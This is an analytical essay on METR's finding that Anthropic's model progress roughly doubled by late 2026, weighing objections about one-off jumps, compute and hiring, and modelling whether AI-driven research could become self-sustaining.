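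Anthropic estimated the speed-up at 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model, the technical document that accompanied the release. Infobae reports that METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

Most of the METR team who worked on the project, though not all, concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was roughly twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR had considered a marked acceleration unlikely because ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on computing power. Some other input would probably have had to grow remarkably, as METR's text on uncutnews.ch explains. Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi. The finding is a little more credible because METR did not expect it.

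### One large model or a faster trend

The philosopher Toby Ord reads the index differently, and 80,000 Hours considers his reading the strongest objection to METR's result. Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier Claude models, and a bigger run usually brings a one-off gain. If one allows for a jump at Mythos, the remaining trend is only about 1.4 times as steep as before.

Anthropic's figures from the spring make this quite plausible. When it released Claude Opus 4.7, the company fitted a line to the scores of its best models up to Opus 4.6 and got a slope of about 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of it. A lab that improves at 1.9 times its old pace for a year ends up about eleven months ahead of its old trend, while one that makes a five-month jump and improves at 1.4 times its old pace for a year ends up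 about ten months ahead. The two readings therefore predict nearly the same scores for autumn 2026, so it isn't surprising that they are hard to tell apart using the index.

Opus 4.7 is also some evidence for Ord. It came out after Mythos but is a smaller model, and it was only about one point above the old line, well within the margin of error. If Anthropic's methods had suddenly improved across the board, Opus 4.7 would probably have scored well above the line too. Todd had raised a similar possibility in the spring. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that it was about five times as large, and he doubted that Anthropic could keep growing its training runs at that rate.

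The three unreleased models are evidence against the simplest explanation, that Mythos was a jump and nothing else changed. One could defend that explanation using only the public models, as thezvi acknowledges, but he argues that the unreleased ones rule it out. METR also thought they made a lasting change more plausible than a single jump. Ord's 1.4 is a compromise between the two, because it includes both a jump and a smaller but real change of pace.

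METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This probably doesn't fully answer Ord, because a lab's total computing power can grow steadily while the amount used to train each model rises in jumps. This happens if the lab trains several models of similar size and then a much larger one.

Whether the jump should count depends on what one wants to know. Anthropic's models did improve about as much in one year as they would have in two at the old pace, and a more capable model poses the same risks whether it improved in one step or ten. The difference matters a lot for forecasting next year, because the pace will fall back towards 1.4 unless there is another jump. There might be another. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi argues that the trend broke because Anthropic had become able to make its models usefully larger.

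Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, has a different reply to Ord, which 80,000 Hours relays. He says the index is the only part of METR's analysis Anthropic left unredacted, and that it wasn't METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR says the redacted evidence led it to take the doubling more seriously. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks refuting the index would refute METR, but it requires readers to update on evidence they can't see and that METR itself found ambiguous. A reasonable outsider might put the speed-up somewhere between Ord's figure and METR's, and be unsure about both.

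### Anthropic and the rest of the field

Anthropic's acceleration looks smaller when you compare its models with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. 80,000 Hours gives METR's two explanations, that Anthropic could have been catching up or that its models could have been less tuned to the tests than its rivals' were.

When Mythos appeared, Ramez Naam argued that its gains reflected Anthropic catching up with OpenAI. He converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale and found that Claude had gone from well below OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead of them, without any acceleration of the field as a whole. Greenblatt questioned whether the comparison was meaningful. Thezvi thought it was, but that Mythos should still be compared with earlier Claude models. Those models had scored poorly on the index for particular reasons, and Mythos presumably had the same weaknesses, so Thezvi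 considered its higher score a real break from Claude's earlier results.

Unusually slow growth at Anthropic from 2023 to 2025 would also inflate METR's ratio, and METR lists this possibility among its limitations. If the company's normal pace was 20% higher than the measured one, for example, the speed-up would drop from 1.9 to about 1.6.

A lab that is catching up can learn from what others have already shown to work, so progress should get harder once it reaches the front. By Naam's comparison, Anthropic reached the front in April. The later unreleased models still support a lasting change, which is evidence that catch-up isn't the whole explanation. The economist Karthik Tadepalli also checked the question with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but 80,000 Hours reports that he came away convinced.

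Public estimates across all labs, however, showed no sign of a doubling in the spring of 2026. In Epoch AI's table of record-setting models, the top score rose from 128.8 for OpenAI's leading model in May 2024 to 154.0 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, a gain of between 16 and 17 points a year. At that pace, the best score would have been about 160 when Mythos appeared in April 2026, and at twice that pace it would have been about 167. Epoch had not yet published a score for Mythos, but Todd cites an outside estimate of about 161, converted from Anthropic's own data, and had heard that this was slightly too high.

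A smaller speed-up could easily go unnoticed in the same data. If the pace had risen by 30%, the expected score in April, six months after the supposed change, would have been about 162 instead of 160. Epoch's uncertainty interval for Gemini 3 Pro alone runs from 151.5 to 158.4, which is equivalent to about five months of progress.

METR's result is compatible with this public trend. The public trend follows the best released model from any company, so a lab that starts behind can double its pace for months without affecting it, and models that a lab keeps to itself are never included. The two indices may also weight skills differently. Todd guesses that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch's. If that's right and AI is improving faster at coding than at mathematics, the two indices would diverge even for the same models.

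Charts can also disagree because they compare a model with different groups of models. For example, Todd took two charts of Mythos, one showing it above trend and the other on trend, as evidence that the indices disagreed. A commenter pointed out that both charts used Anthropic's data, and that one of them had placed Mythos among other companies' models.

Todd also mentions that Anthropic had tied its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made its scores too high compared with Epoch's. This kind of mistake spoils comparisons between labs but doesn't affect the figure of 1.9. Shifting a whole scale doesn't change the growth rates, and stretching it evenly multiplies both rates by the same number, so their ratio stays the same.

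Outsiders also learn about a change later than the lab does. METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. The public version put the speed-up below a factor of two. Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, according to Brinsa. Anthropic had thought its private central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but had also called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. Sam McCandlish has since promised, in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, that Anthropic will publish its own analysis of its pace.

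### Tasks that are hard to grade

All of these scores come from tasks with a clear goal and a result that a program or another model can grade. Labs train their models heavily on such tasks, so one would expect the fastest gains there. METR lists this as one reason it might be overstating the acceleration, and says it is even less sure how far the doubling extends to broader, less well-defined work.

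The best public evidence on messier work suggests slower progress. According to Naam, the length of real internal tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolating from METR's benchmark would predict. Part of the reason may be that people give better models harder tasks. The data also cover only OpenAI, and Anthropic has published nothing as detailed. Still, a lab whose models improved twice as fast on graded tasks but hardly any faster on other work would be in a very different position from a lab whose models improved faster on everything, and METR's published result fits both.

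The index can also understate acceleration. 80,000 Hours points out that progress on mathematics benchmarks hasn't sped up much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Once a model gets nearly every gradable question right, further progress barely raises its score. METR's text on uncutnews.ch gives this kind of gap between scores and ability as one reason it might be understating the acceleration, along with signs that some of Anthropic's growth rates had recently risen further.

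### Time horizons and discoveries

METR's benchmark measures models by task length rather than in the artificial points of an index. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR runs a model on many tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve of its success rate against task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

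Time horizons have grown exponentially, so acceleration means a shorter doubling time. METR originally estimated one doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. After METR updated its tasks in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about 10-fold a year, but predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Labs had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning from a small base, which they can't keep doing once it makes up a sizable fraction of their computing budget.

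This measure should have been ideal for checking METR's finding at Anthropic, but METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and Mythos Preview had already reached that limit by the spring. Some people have instead estimated a time horizon from Mythos's index score. Todd got about 40 hours, and *Over eight months of progress in two* got 87. Both estimates rely on Anthropic's index, so they can't be used to check it independently, and they differ by about a factor of two.

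Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that the tasks have run out only at a 50% success rate, with plenty of room left at 80% and even more at 95%. Todd had proposed the 80% horizon as a test before METR measured Mythos. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about one hour, and he thought that about six hours for Mythos would match the acceleration on Anthropic's index. But no result from one model could have distinguished a jump from a faster trend.

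One could also count the discoveries AI helps people make instead of using tests. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. Unlike a benchmark score, a count of discoveries has no upper limit, and nobody can train a model on the answers to unsolved problems.

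A count of discoveries depends on how many people are looking and how good their tools are. Mythos found thousands of serious security flaws within a few months, partly because people used it to search a great deal of software at once. The count would have risen steeply even if Anthropic had never trained another model, and it will fall as the easily found flaws run out. Discoveries also vary enormously in importance, and some become public long after the work is done. Discovery counts are therefore better evidence that AI has become useful for research than of when the pace of model improvement changed.

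## Working out how much of the speed-up is due to AI

Anthropic's models are probably improving faster than they used to, but AI needn't be the reason, because the company has also hired people and added computing power. To work out AI's share of the speed-up, one has to estimate how fast the models would have improved with the same staff, money and chips but without AI's help.

### A lab without AI

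Nobody can observe how the same lab would have progressed without AI. Anthropic could in principle take Claude away from half of its researchers for a year, but the two halves would still share code and ideas and work on the same models. Any estimate of AI's contribution therefore relies partly on a thought experiment.

In a Redwood Research blog post questioning Anthropic's reported 4-fold uplift, Greenblatt proposed a precise definition of the term. In his thought experiment, Anthropic's technical staff lose all AI assistance but get four hours of work done in every hour, including in meetings and while thinking. If Anthropic would be equally happy with this arrangement and its current one, the uplift is 4. Headcount and chips stay the same, so the comparison measures only what AI adds to people's work.

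The Slack polls asked Anthropic's staff to compare their productivity with what it would be without AI, so even accurate answers would overstate AI's part in the speed-up. Staff already used some AI between March 2024 and October 2025, the period that METR compares with the past year. Suppose AI made them 1.3 times as productive then as they would have been without it, and makes them 2.6 times as productive now. The full uplift is 2.6, but only the doubling since then can explain why progress sped up.

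### What else could have caused it

A cause can explain a speed-up in progress only if it has grown faster than before. If a lab triples its training compute every year, the extra compute may account for much of its progress, but it can't explain why the lab made twice as much progress this year as last year.

If faster growth in training compute had caused the acceleration, Anthropic's training runs would have started growing faster around October 2025, and its new models would be no better than the old trend predicts for runs of their size. METR saw the company's figures and is confident that this wasn't the cause. METR's statement doesn't cover the computing power that labs use to test ideas and run agents, so 80,000 Hours overstates the finding when it describes METR as having ruled out "more computing power".

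Faster growth in experiment compute could explain the speed-up, because researchers could learn more from small models while training runs kept to their old schedule. Monthly records of each research team's computing use would provide much of the evidence needed to check this. Experiment compute is an unlikely cause if it has grown no faster since October 2025 than before, or if the teams that gained the most chips have made no more progress than the others.

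Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR hiring was probably the biggest factor. If so, headcount should have grown unusually fast some months before the speed-up, and new staff should be responsible for many of the recent advances. Only enormous hiring could explain a doubling by itself. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling the pace requires each researcher to work 3.5 times as fast. Having 3.5 times as many researchers would probably achieve less, because they have to coordinate and often try the same ideas. But hiring could easily explain part of the speed-up. If Anthropic has 30% more researchers than its old hiring trend would have given it, the formula suggests a pace up to 15% higher.

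Better data could explain much of the speed-up. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress might come from better data rather than new algorithms, although it warns that existing estimates are extremely uncertain. A lab could test this by training a small model with last year's methods on this year's data. If the result is nearly as good as this year's small models, most of the improvement came from the data. Part of that improvement would still be due to AI, since AI now writes and filters some of the data.

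A research breakthrough would probably cause a sudden gain in every model that uses it, and then progress would return to its old rate. But some discoveries lead to a long series of further gains, as reasoning models seem to have done since 2024. When Mythos appeared, Todd raised the similar possibility that models might be learning general skills for working as agents. This would make their scores on agent benchmarks rise faster and faster even if AI gave researchers no help. If so, the rise in scores should have sped up much more on agent tasks than on other tasks.

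The computing power a lab uses to run agents is harder to treat as a separate cause of the speed-up, because the agents can't run without it. If research sped up most in the teams that used the most computing power on agents, the cause could be either the extra computing power or better models, since teams run more agents when agents become more useful.

### METR's estimate

METR's best guess is that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. It thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. On the simplest reading of that figure, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, AI added 0.8 times the old pace, and without AI Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times the old pace.

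Brinsa describes the 80% as METR's own subjective estimate, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, even though they know the company's research best. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted it. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, Sam McCandlish says that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up could give other labs "a roadmap" for going faster. This faintly suggests that Anthropic's methods matter as well as its models, because a rival can copy a way of working more easily than it can copy Claude.

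The public evidence for the 80% consists mainly of timing and interviews. 80,000 Hours points out that the speed-up seems to have begun in October 2025, around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. But a model that reached Anthropic's staff that autumn came out of research done in the preceding months, when Claude was weaker, so a speed-up caused by AI should have begun somewhat later. METR's view that other causes mattered a lot in late 2025 would explain the early start, but the start date would then be little evidence of AI's role. There are also too few models to show exactly when the trend changed.

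The interviews are better evidence of how AI could speed up research than of how much it has. In one interview that Brinsa describes, a researcher said some experiments hadn't seemed worth a day or two of coding, but with AI's help staff now test many more ideas. Another researcher credited AI with some very promising discoveries, because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". These accounts are believable, but researchers see Claude on their screens all day and could easily overlook the effect of getting a larger share of the company's chips.

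80,000 Hours also argues that a hiring spree, a trove of new data or a breakthrough may have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted. This is a good argument against one-off causes, but it's weaker against causes that continue, such as a permanently higher rate of hiring or a discovery that takes a year or two to exploit fully. The speed-up has lasted only about a year, so a continuing cause like these could have sustained it.

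METR's account of how AI's share has changed may also be evidence about the pace. Suppose the pace doubled in late 2025, and AI caused 40% of the increase. If the pace is still double but AI now causes 80% of the increase, the contribution of everything else must have shrunk from 0.6 to 0.2 of the original pace. That is possible, but it would be a coincidence if other causes faded just as AI's contribution grew. It seems more plausible that the speed-up was smaller at first and has grown with AI's contribution, in which case the average over the past year understates the current pace.

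### Tadepalli's objection

Karthik Tadepalli argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (28 November 2026) that increased computing power caused much of the speed-up that METR attributes to AI. Tadepalli, whose own check of public data had supported METR's doubling, accepts that Anthropic sped up and that AI makes its researchers more productive. But he argues that a sensible lab would respond to more productive researchers by giving them more chips for experiments, since trying more ideas takes more computing power.

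He uses Greenblatt's formula, in which the pace of progress is labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45, though he says his main result doesn't depend on this particular equation. Because the exponents add up to 1, the benefit of one more chip depends only on the ratio of labour to compute. When AI doubles labour, an extra chip becomes about 46% more valuable, since more ideas are waiting for a test. If chips cost the same as before, the lab should keep adding them until it has doubled its experiment compute too. In general, if AI multiplies labour by *K* and the lab multiplies compute by *K* in response:

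pace of progress = *K*^0.55 × *K*^0.45 = *K*

An uplift of 2 is then enough to double the pace, compared with 3.5 without extra compute. This makes METR's doubling easier to reconcile with modest estimates of uplift, such as Kwa's 2.5.

Tadepalli divides the credit according to the exponents, with 55% for AI and 45% for compute. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports the resulting split of METR's 80% as 44 percentage points for AI (0.55 × 80) and 36 for compute (0.45 × 80). The remaining 20% is unexplained.

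This assumes that METR's 80% already includes the effect of the extra experiment compute, which it must if Anthropic behaved as Tadepalli expects. Otherwise AI alone would account for 80% of the speed-up and the extra compute for a further 65% (80 × 45/55), a total of 145%. So either METR credited AI with the effect of compute that AI made worthwhile, or Anthropic added much less compute than the model predicts.

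### What would have to be true for 80% to stand

Anthropic might have added less compute because chips became more expensive to obtain. It can get more experiment compute by buying chips, or by taking them from training and from paying customers, and it would presumably give up the least valuable uses first. Let the cost of an extra unit of compute rise by a factor of 2^*g* each time the lab doubles its experiment compute. The same model then gives:

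AI's share of the credit that AI and compute divide = (0.55 + *g*) / (1 + *g*)

AI's share of the speed-up is 55% at *g* = 0, where the cost of a unit of compute never rises. The share reaches 80% at *g* = 1.25, where each doubling of compute makes the next unit about 2.4 times as expensive. That is close to the 2.5 that Barlark reports from Tadepalli's post. At that rate of increase, a lab whose labour doubled would add only 24% more compute instead of 100%.

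That is a sharp rise in cost, but perhaps not absurd for a company with a fixed number of chips and customers waiting for them. But if experiments use only a small part of Anthropic's chips, the company could double the experiments without giving up much. The model also assumes that labour and compute can substitute for each other fairly easily. According to Barlark, Tadepalli calculates that if they are complements, each of little use without more of the other, AI's share stays below 75% even if the cost rises fourfold with each doubling.

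Anthropic might also have been slow to reallocate its compute. For this to explain how AI could have caused 80% of the speed-up, the company must have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds this very hard to believe, since he expects frontier labs to reconsider their compute allocation every month.

Even if one of these conditions holds, AI accounts for only 80% of the speed-up that comes from AI and compute together. If other causes still account for 20% of the whole speed-up, AI's share of the whole is 64%.

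Alternatively, progress might depend much more on labour than Greenblatt's exponents imply. With exponents of 0.9 for labour and 0.1 for compute, AI would account for 72% of the whole speed-up, which is close to METR's figure. Tadepalli responds, in Barlark's summary, that spending on staff is lower than spending on research compute, according to Epoch AI's estimates. A company that divides its budget well spends on each input in proportion to what it contributes, so labour's exponent should be below one half. But this rule holds only if the company can buy as much of each input as it wants at the going price. Top researchers are scarce, and they may contribute much more than they cost.

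A more basic weakness is that Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, whereas METR saw internal data on how the company used its compute. He notes that METR's public text rules out only training compute as a cause. METR also reports no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months, which he takes as a sign that Anthropic can add more. Barlark quotes one of METR's interviewees as "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". This supports the idea that faster coding makes compute more valuable. But if Anthropic had added compute in proportion to uplift, researchers should feel no shorter of it than before. The complaint is also some evidence that compute has lagged, which would raise AI's share of the shared credit above 55%.

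### Compute that AI made worthwhile

METR and Tadepalli could agree on every fact and still attribute different shares of the speed-up to AI. Suppose AI doubles labour, the lab doubles its experiment compute in response, and the pace of progress doubles. AI's share of the increase then depends on which comparison each of them makes.

| Comparison | Change in pace | AI's share of the increase |
|---|---|---|
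| Give the old lab AI but no extra chips | From 1 to 1.46 | 46% |
| Divide the credit by the exponents, as Tadepalli does | None | 55% |
| Take AI away from the new lab but leave it the extra chips | From 2 to 1.37 | 63% |
| Take AI away, along with the chips that only AI made worthwhile | From 2 to 1 | 100% |

The shares differ because AI and chips are worth more together than separately. AI's share is 63% if we compare the lab's progress with what it could have done with the same chips but no AI. The share is 100% if we compare it with what would have happened had AI never become useful, because the lab would then have had no reason to buy the chips. An 80% estimate is hard to interpret without knowing which comparison METR had in mind, and members of its team may well have had different ones in mind.

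### The cost of running agents

Dean Ball accepts that training compute didn't cause the acceleration, but notes that Anthropic's software engineering, experiment design, synthetic data and analysis all run on inference compute, the computing power that runs finished models. He says every frontier lab has increased its inference compute enormously since METR's baseline period. As an indication of scale, Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026.

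Tadepalli's formula counts the agents' work as labour and leaves the chips that run them out of experiment compute. AI's 44% therefore depends partly on how much compute the lab uses to run agents. Suppose agents' useful work grows sixfold in a year, because the lab runs twice as many of them and each gets three times as much done. Better models account for the threefold gain, but the lab had to pay for the extra compute to run twice as many agents.

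A lab could separate the effect of better models from that of more spending by giving last year's model this year's budget, and this year's model last year's budget. If the old model got nearly as much done with the larger budget, spending would explain most of the speed-up. That seems unlikely. Running thousands of copies of a model that loses track of its task after a few minutes doesn't make it a good researcher, and someone would still have to check all the output. Better models probably came first and made the spending worthwhile. Ball is still right that a lab can expand the agents' contribution only as far as it can pay for chips.

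### Why the split matters

A speed-up from buying chips has limits that outsiders can estimate. The lab has to raise the money, a supplier has to make the chips, and a government can count them or restrict their sale. When the supply of chips stops growing faster than before, that part of the speed-up ends. A speed-up from better models is much harder to put a limit on, because the lab can install a better model on the chips it already has, and nobody can say in advance how much the next one will help.

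Tadepalli concludes that his result supports restricting the computing power labs use for research. The case for such a rule doesn't depend entirely on how he divides the credit, because AI and experiment compute work together. In his model, a lab with an uplift of 2 doubles its pace if it can also double its experiment compute, but reaches only 1.46 times its old pace if a rule holds compute fixed. The rule would therefore remove more than half of the speed-up, however one divides the credit. Progress would still accelerate if models kept improving, and an uplift of 3.5 would bring the lab back to double its old pace under the same cap. The rule would also be hard to enforce, because a lab can switch chips between serving customers and running experiments without buying anything.

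The split also affects Anthropic's obligations. Cotra explains that the company's safety policy has a threshold for a doubling of progress plausibly attributable to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs. If extra experiment compute counts as a separate input, Anthropic could argue that AI caused less than half of the speed-up, but if it counts as a consequence of AI, then AI caused most of it.

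## When a speed-up feeds itself

AI could have caused all of Anthropic's speed-up without starting a runaway process. Whether the pace keeps rising depends on how much research each better model adds and how much harder the next improvement is to find. Economists have modelled these two effects in other industries for decades, and several groups have now applied the same model to AI.

### A model with two exponents

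Let *A* stand for the level of a lab's software, meaning its training methods, data and code. If *A* doubles, the lab can train a model of the same ability with half the computing power. Anthropic calls such an improvement a compute multiplier. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes, the company explains that a 4x multiplier lets it train a model with 25 units of computing power instead of 100. It adds that multipliers "stack", because each one reduces the computing power still needed after the earlier ones.

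Stacking alone isn't acceleration. Three doublings in a row multiply *A* by eight, but if a lab finds one each year, its software doubles every twelve months indefinitely. Anthropic also makes the bolder claim that Claude will eventually discover multipliers by itself, so that they arrive faster and faster. The standard model of research, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, shows what that would take:

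growth rate of *A* = constant × (research input)^*a* × *A*^(−*b*)

Research input combines the work of people and agents with the computing power they use for experiments. The exponent *a* measures how much extra research helps. At *a* = 1, twice the research brings twice the growth, and lower values account for people or agents duplicating work. The exponent *b* measures how fast ideas get harder to find. At *b* = 0 they don't get harder, and at *b* = 1 each doubling of *A* halves the growth that a given amount of research produces.

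Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the case that Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines. Each time *A* doubles, the same chips might run twice as many agents, or the same number of better ones. If research input rises in step with *A*, the formula becomes:

growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(*a* − *b*)

Each doubling takes 2^(*b* − *a*) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if *a* exceeds *b* and slows if *b* exceeds *a*. Even a small difference between the exponents has a large effect over time. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the tenth takes about 6.4 months when *a* exceeds *b* by 0.1, and about 22.4 months when *b* exceeds *a* by 0.1.

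| *a* | *b* | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 12 months | 10.4 months | 9.1 months | 5.8 years |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 12 months | 13.8 months | 15.8 months | 20 years |

With *a* at 0.8 and *b* at 0.6, each doubling is enough shorter than the last that even an endless series of them would take less than eight years. Taken literally, the software would be infinitely good by then. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Something would obviously intervene first. The early years are more informative. A loop can feed itself and still look like ordinary progress for a long time, since the pace of improvement here takes five doublings,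 or nearly four years, to reach twice its starting level.

### Experiments on a fixed supply of chips

The number of agents might double whenever *A* does, but agents also need chips to test their ideas on. Greenblatt's formula weights labour at 0.55 and experiment compute at 0.45. If experiment compute stays fixed, the effective *a* therefore falls from 0.8 to 0.44 (0.8 × 0.55), which is below 0.6. The case that accelerated before now slows down, with successive doublings taking 12, 13.4 and 15 months.

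Better algorithms can also make experiments cheaper, though. If each doubling of *A* halves the cost of every experiment, the same chips run twice as many and the effective *a* returns to 0.8. Experiments may get only part of the benefit. If the number a lab can run grows as *A*^φ, then:

effective *a* = 0.8 × (0.55 + 0.45φ)

The loop accelerates again once φ is above 0.44. Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham's group discusses, estimated that pretraining methods became 2.5 times as efficient each year for frontier-sized models but only 1.5 times for small ones. Researchers do most of their testing on small models, so these figures suggest that φ is about 0.44 (ln 1.5 / ln 2.5), almost exactly at the boundary. The match is a coincidence, since the values of *a* and *b* are only illustrative, but it shows that a small change in any of these values could determine whether the loop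 accelerates.

At the extreme, a new method might help only in training runs too large for the lab's chips. With a fixed supply of chips, software progress would then eventually stop raising capability. Cunningham and colleagues model this case but aren't sure it describes AI. Labs may have found methods that favour large models because they were building large models, and a lab short of chips would have good reason to look for other methods.

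The weight of 0.55 may also hold only for modest changes. If agents and experiment compute are poor substitutes, labour matters less and less as the agents multiply, and the effective *a* falls towards zero. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well the two substitute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Both later joined Cunningham's group, which describes those findings as inconclusive in its paper. The group proposes an experiment in which labs randomly assign extra researchers to some teams and extra compute to others. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

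### When AI does only part of the research

Partial automation weakens the loop in much the same way. Suppose AI does a share *f* of the research and a fixed number of people do the rest. If the two kinds of work combine as labour and compute do in Greenblatt's formula, *a* effectively becomes *a* × *f*. With *a* at 0.8 and *b* at 0.6, AI would have to do more than three quarters of the research before progress could accelerate by itself, even if experiments cost nothing. Because *f* weights each task by its importance to progress, Anthropic's 26% can't simply be used for *f*.

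But progress can speed up while the automated share of research is growing, because each newly automated task brings a gain. A lab that goes from automating a quarter of its research to automating all of it could get faster throughout that period, then slow down if *a* is smaller than *b*. METR found that most of the AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic came from people using models as research assistants, but it also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", as quoted in The Indian Express. If so, some of the acceleration over the next year or two may come from automating more of the research.

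AI also helps with some parts of training much more than others, which Cunningham and colleagues expect to produce "growth spurts". Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If that process comes to need a tenth of the computing power it did before, the total falls to 55%, so the lab's software is about 1.8 times as efficient. Even if the process needed no computing power at all, the software would only be twice as efficient. Some processes also have a natural limit. If the low-level code that runs calculations on the chips is already 50% efficient, its efficiency can at most double. The biggest spurts will probably come where checking results takes few resources, such as making a model run faster, and the smallest where it takes many, such as designing a new kind of network.

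A loop needs only the skills that improve algorithms, so it could sustain itself without making AI much better at most other things. A model might keep improving at those skills while its judgement in messier areas improved at the old pace, although Cunningham and colleagues note that a narrow system might happen to find a method that helps everywhere.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that fully automating tasks would suddenly change the pace. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is hard to specify but still essential. He also worries that ideas become more alike when everyone uses the same few models. That would lower *a* in the formula, because a thousand agents that think of the same experiment contribute little more than one.

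There is some evidence of this kind of diminishing return. Researchers at METR had agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Returns to human labour diminished much more slowly, with each 1% gain in speed costing around $2,500. The agents' curve comes from a single run, and newer models may keep finding improvements for longer.

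### Estimating the return to research

It's hard to measure *a* and *b* separately, but easier to estimate their ratio. Suppose research input grows steadily and software also improves steadily. The growth rate of *A* isn't changing, so the push from extra research must exactly offset the drag from harder ideas. That gives:

*a*/*b* = growth rate of software / growth rate of research input

Economists call this ratio the return to research. If it is above 1 and research input keeps up with software, a fully automated loop accelerates. How quickly it accelerates also depends on the size of the two values. With values of 0.4 and 0.3, doubling times would shrink only about half as fast as with 0.8 and 0.6, though the ratio is the same.

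Ideas do seem to get harder to find in AI, as they do in farming and semiconductors. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by researchers at Epoch AI, and by Eth and Davidson at Forethought, that software progress doesn't sustain itself on past ideas alone. That means *b* is above zero, and any lasting acceleration has to come from AI adding to the research.

To calculate AI's return to research, Cunningham's group starts with a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI researchers that pretraining methods became three times as efficient each year. Research input has also grown about threefold a year. Staff numbers at frontier labs have multiplied by two to three each year, and the world's stock of AI chips by about 3.3. Because efficiency and input grew at about the same rate, the return to research is about 1, the boundary between accelerating and fading.

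Published estimates of software progress vary too much for that figure to be reliable. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a yearly gain of 1.5-fold for small models, which implies a return of about 0.4, and 2.5-fold for frontier models, which implies about 0.8. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated a 3.5-fold gain for the whole of training, which implies 1.1. A 2026 Epoch AI article put the gain at tenfold, which implies 2.1.

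Research input may also be growing much faster now. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share must have started at 1% or less. If other labs have done something similar, the old estimate of threefold growth in research input no longer applies to them.

### How strong the loop was in 2026

The simple model assumes that doubling the software doubles the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* replaces this assumption with two steps that one can try to measure. More efficient software makes a model more capable, and a more capable model adds to the research. Acceleration sustains itself, without any growth in staff or chips, if:

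return to research × research gained per index point × index points gained from better software > 1

The index is Epoch's ECI, and the return to research is about 1, as above. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from the relation between training compute and index scores that software progress adds about 6.5 points for each unit of natural-log growth in efficiency, or 4.5 points for each doubling. So for a speed-up to feed itself, each index point has to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

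The actual gain per point seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. If Anthropic's staff were right that they had become four times as productive by the spring of 2026, each point raised productivity by about 9%, since 1.09^16 is roughly 4. Cunningham and colleagues think that the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and that even a fourfold gain falls short of what the loop needs.

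Even this overstates the loop's strength, because it ignores the need for experiment compute. Applying Greenblatt's weight of 0.55, and then the lower estimates of uplift, gives a much weaker loop.

| Researcher uplift in the first half of 2026 | Research gained per index point | Strength of the loop (above 1, it sustains itself) |
|---|---|---|
| 4, with all of it counting as research input | 9% | 0.56 |
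| 4, with a labour weight of 0.55 | 5% | 0.31 |
| 2.5 (Kwa's central estimate), with the same weight | 3% | 0.20 |
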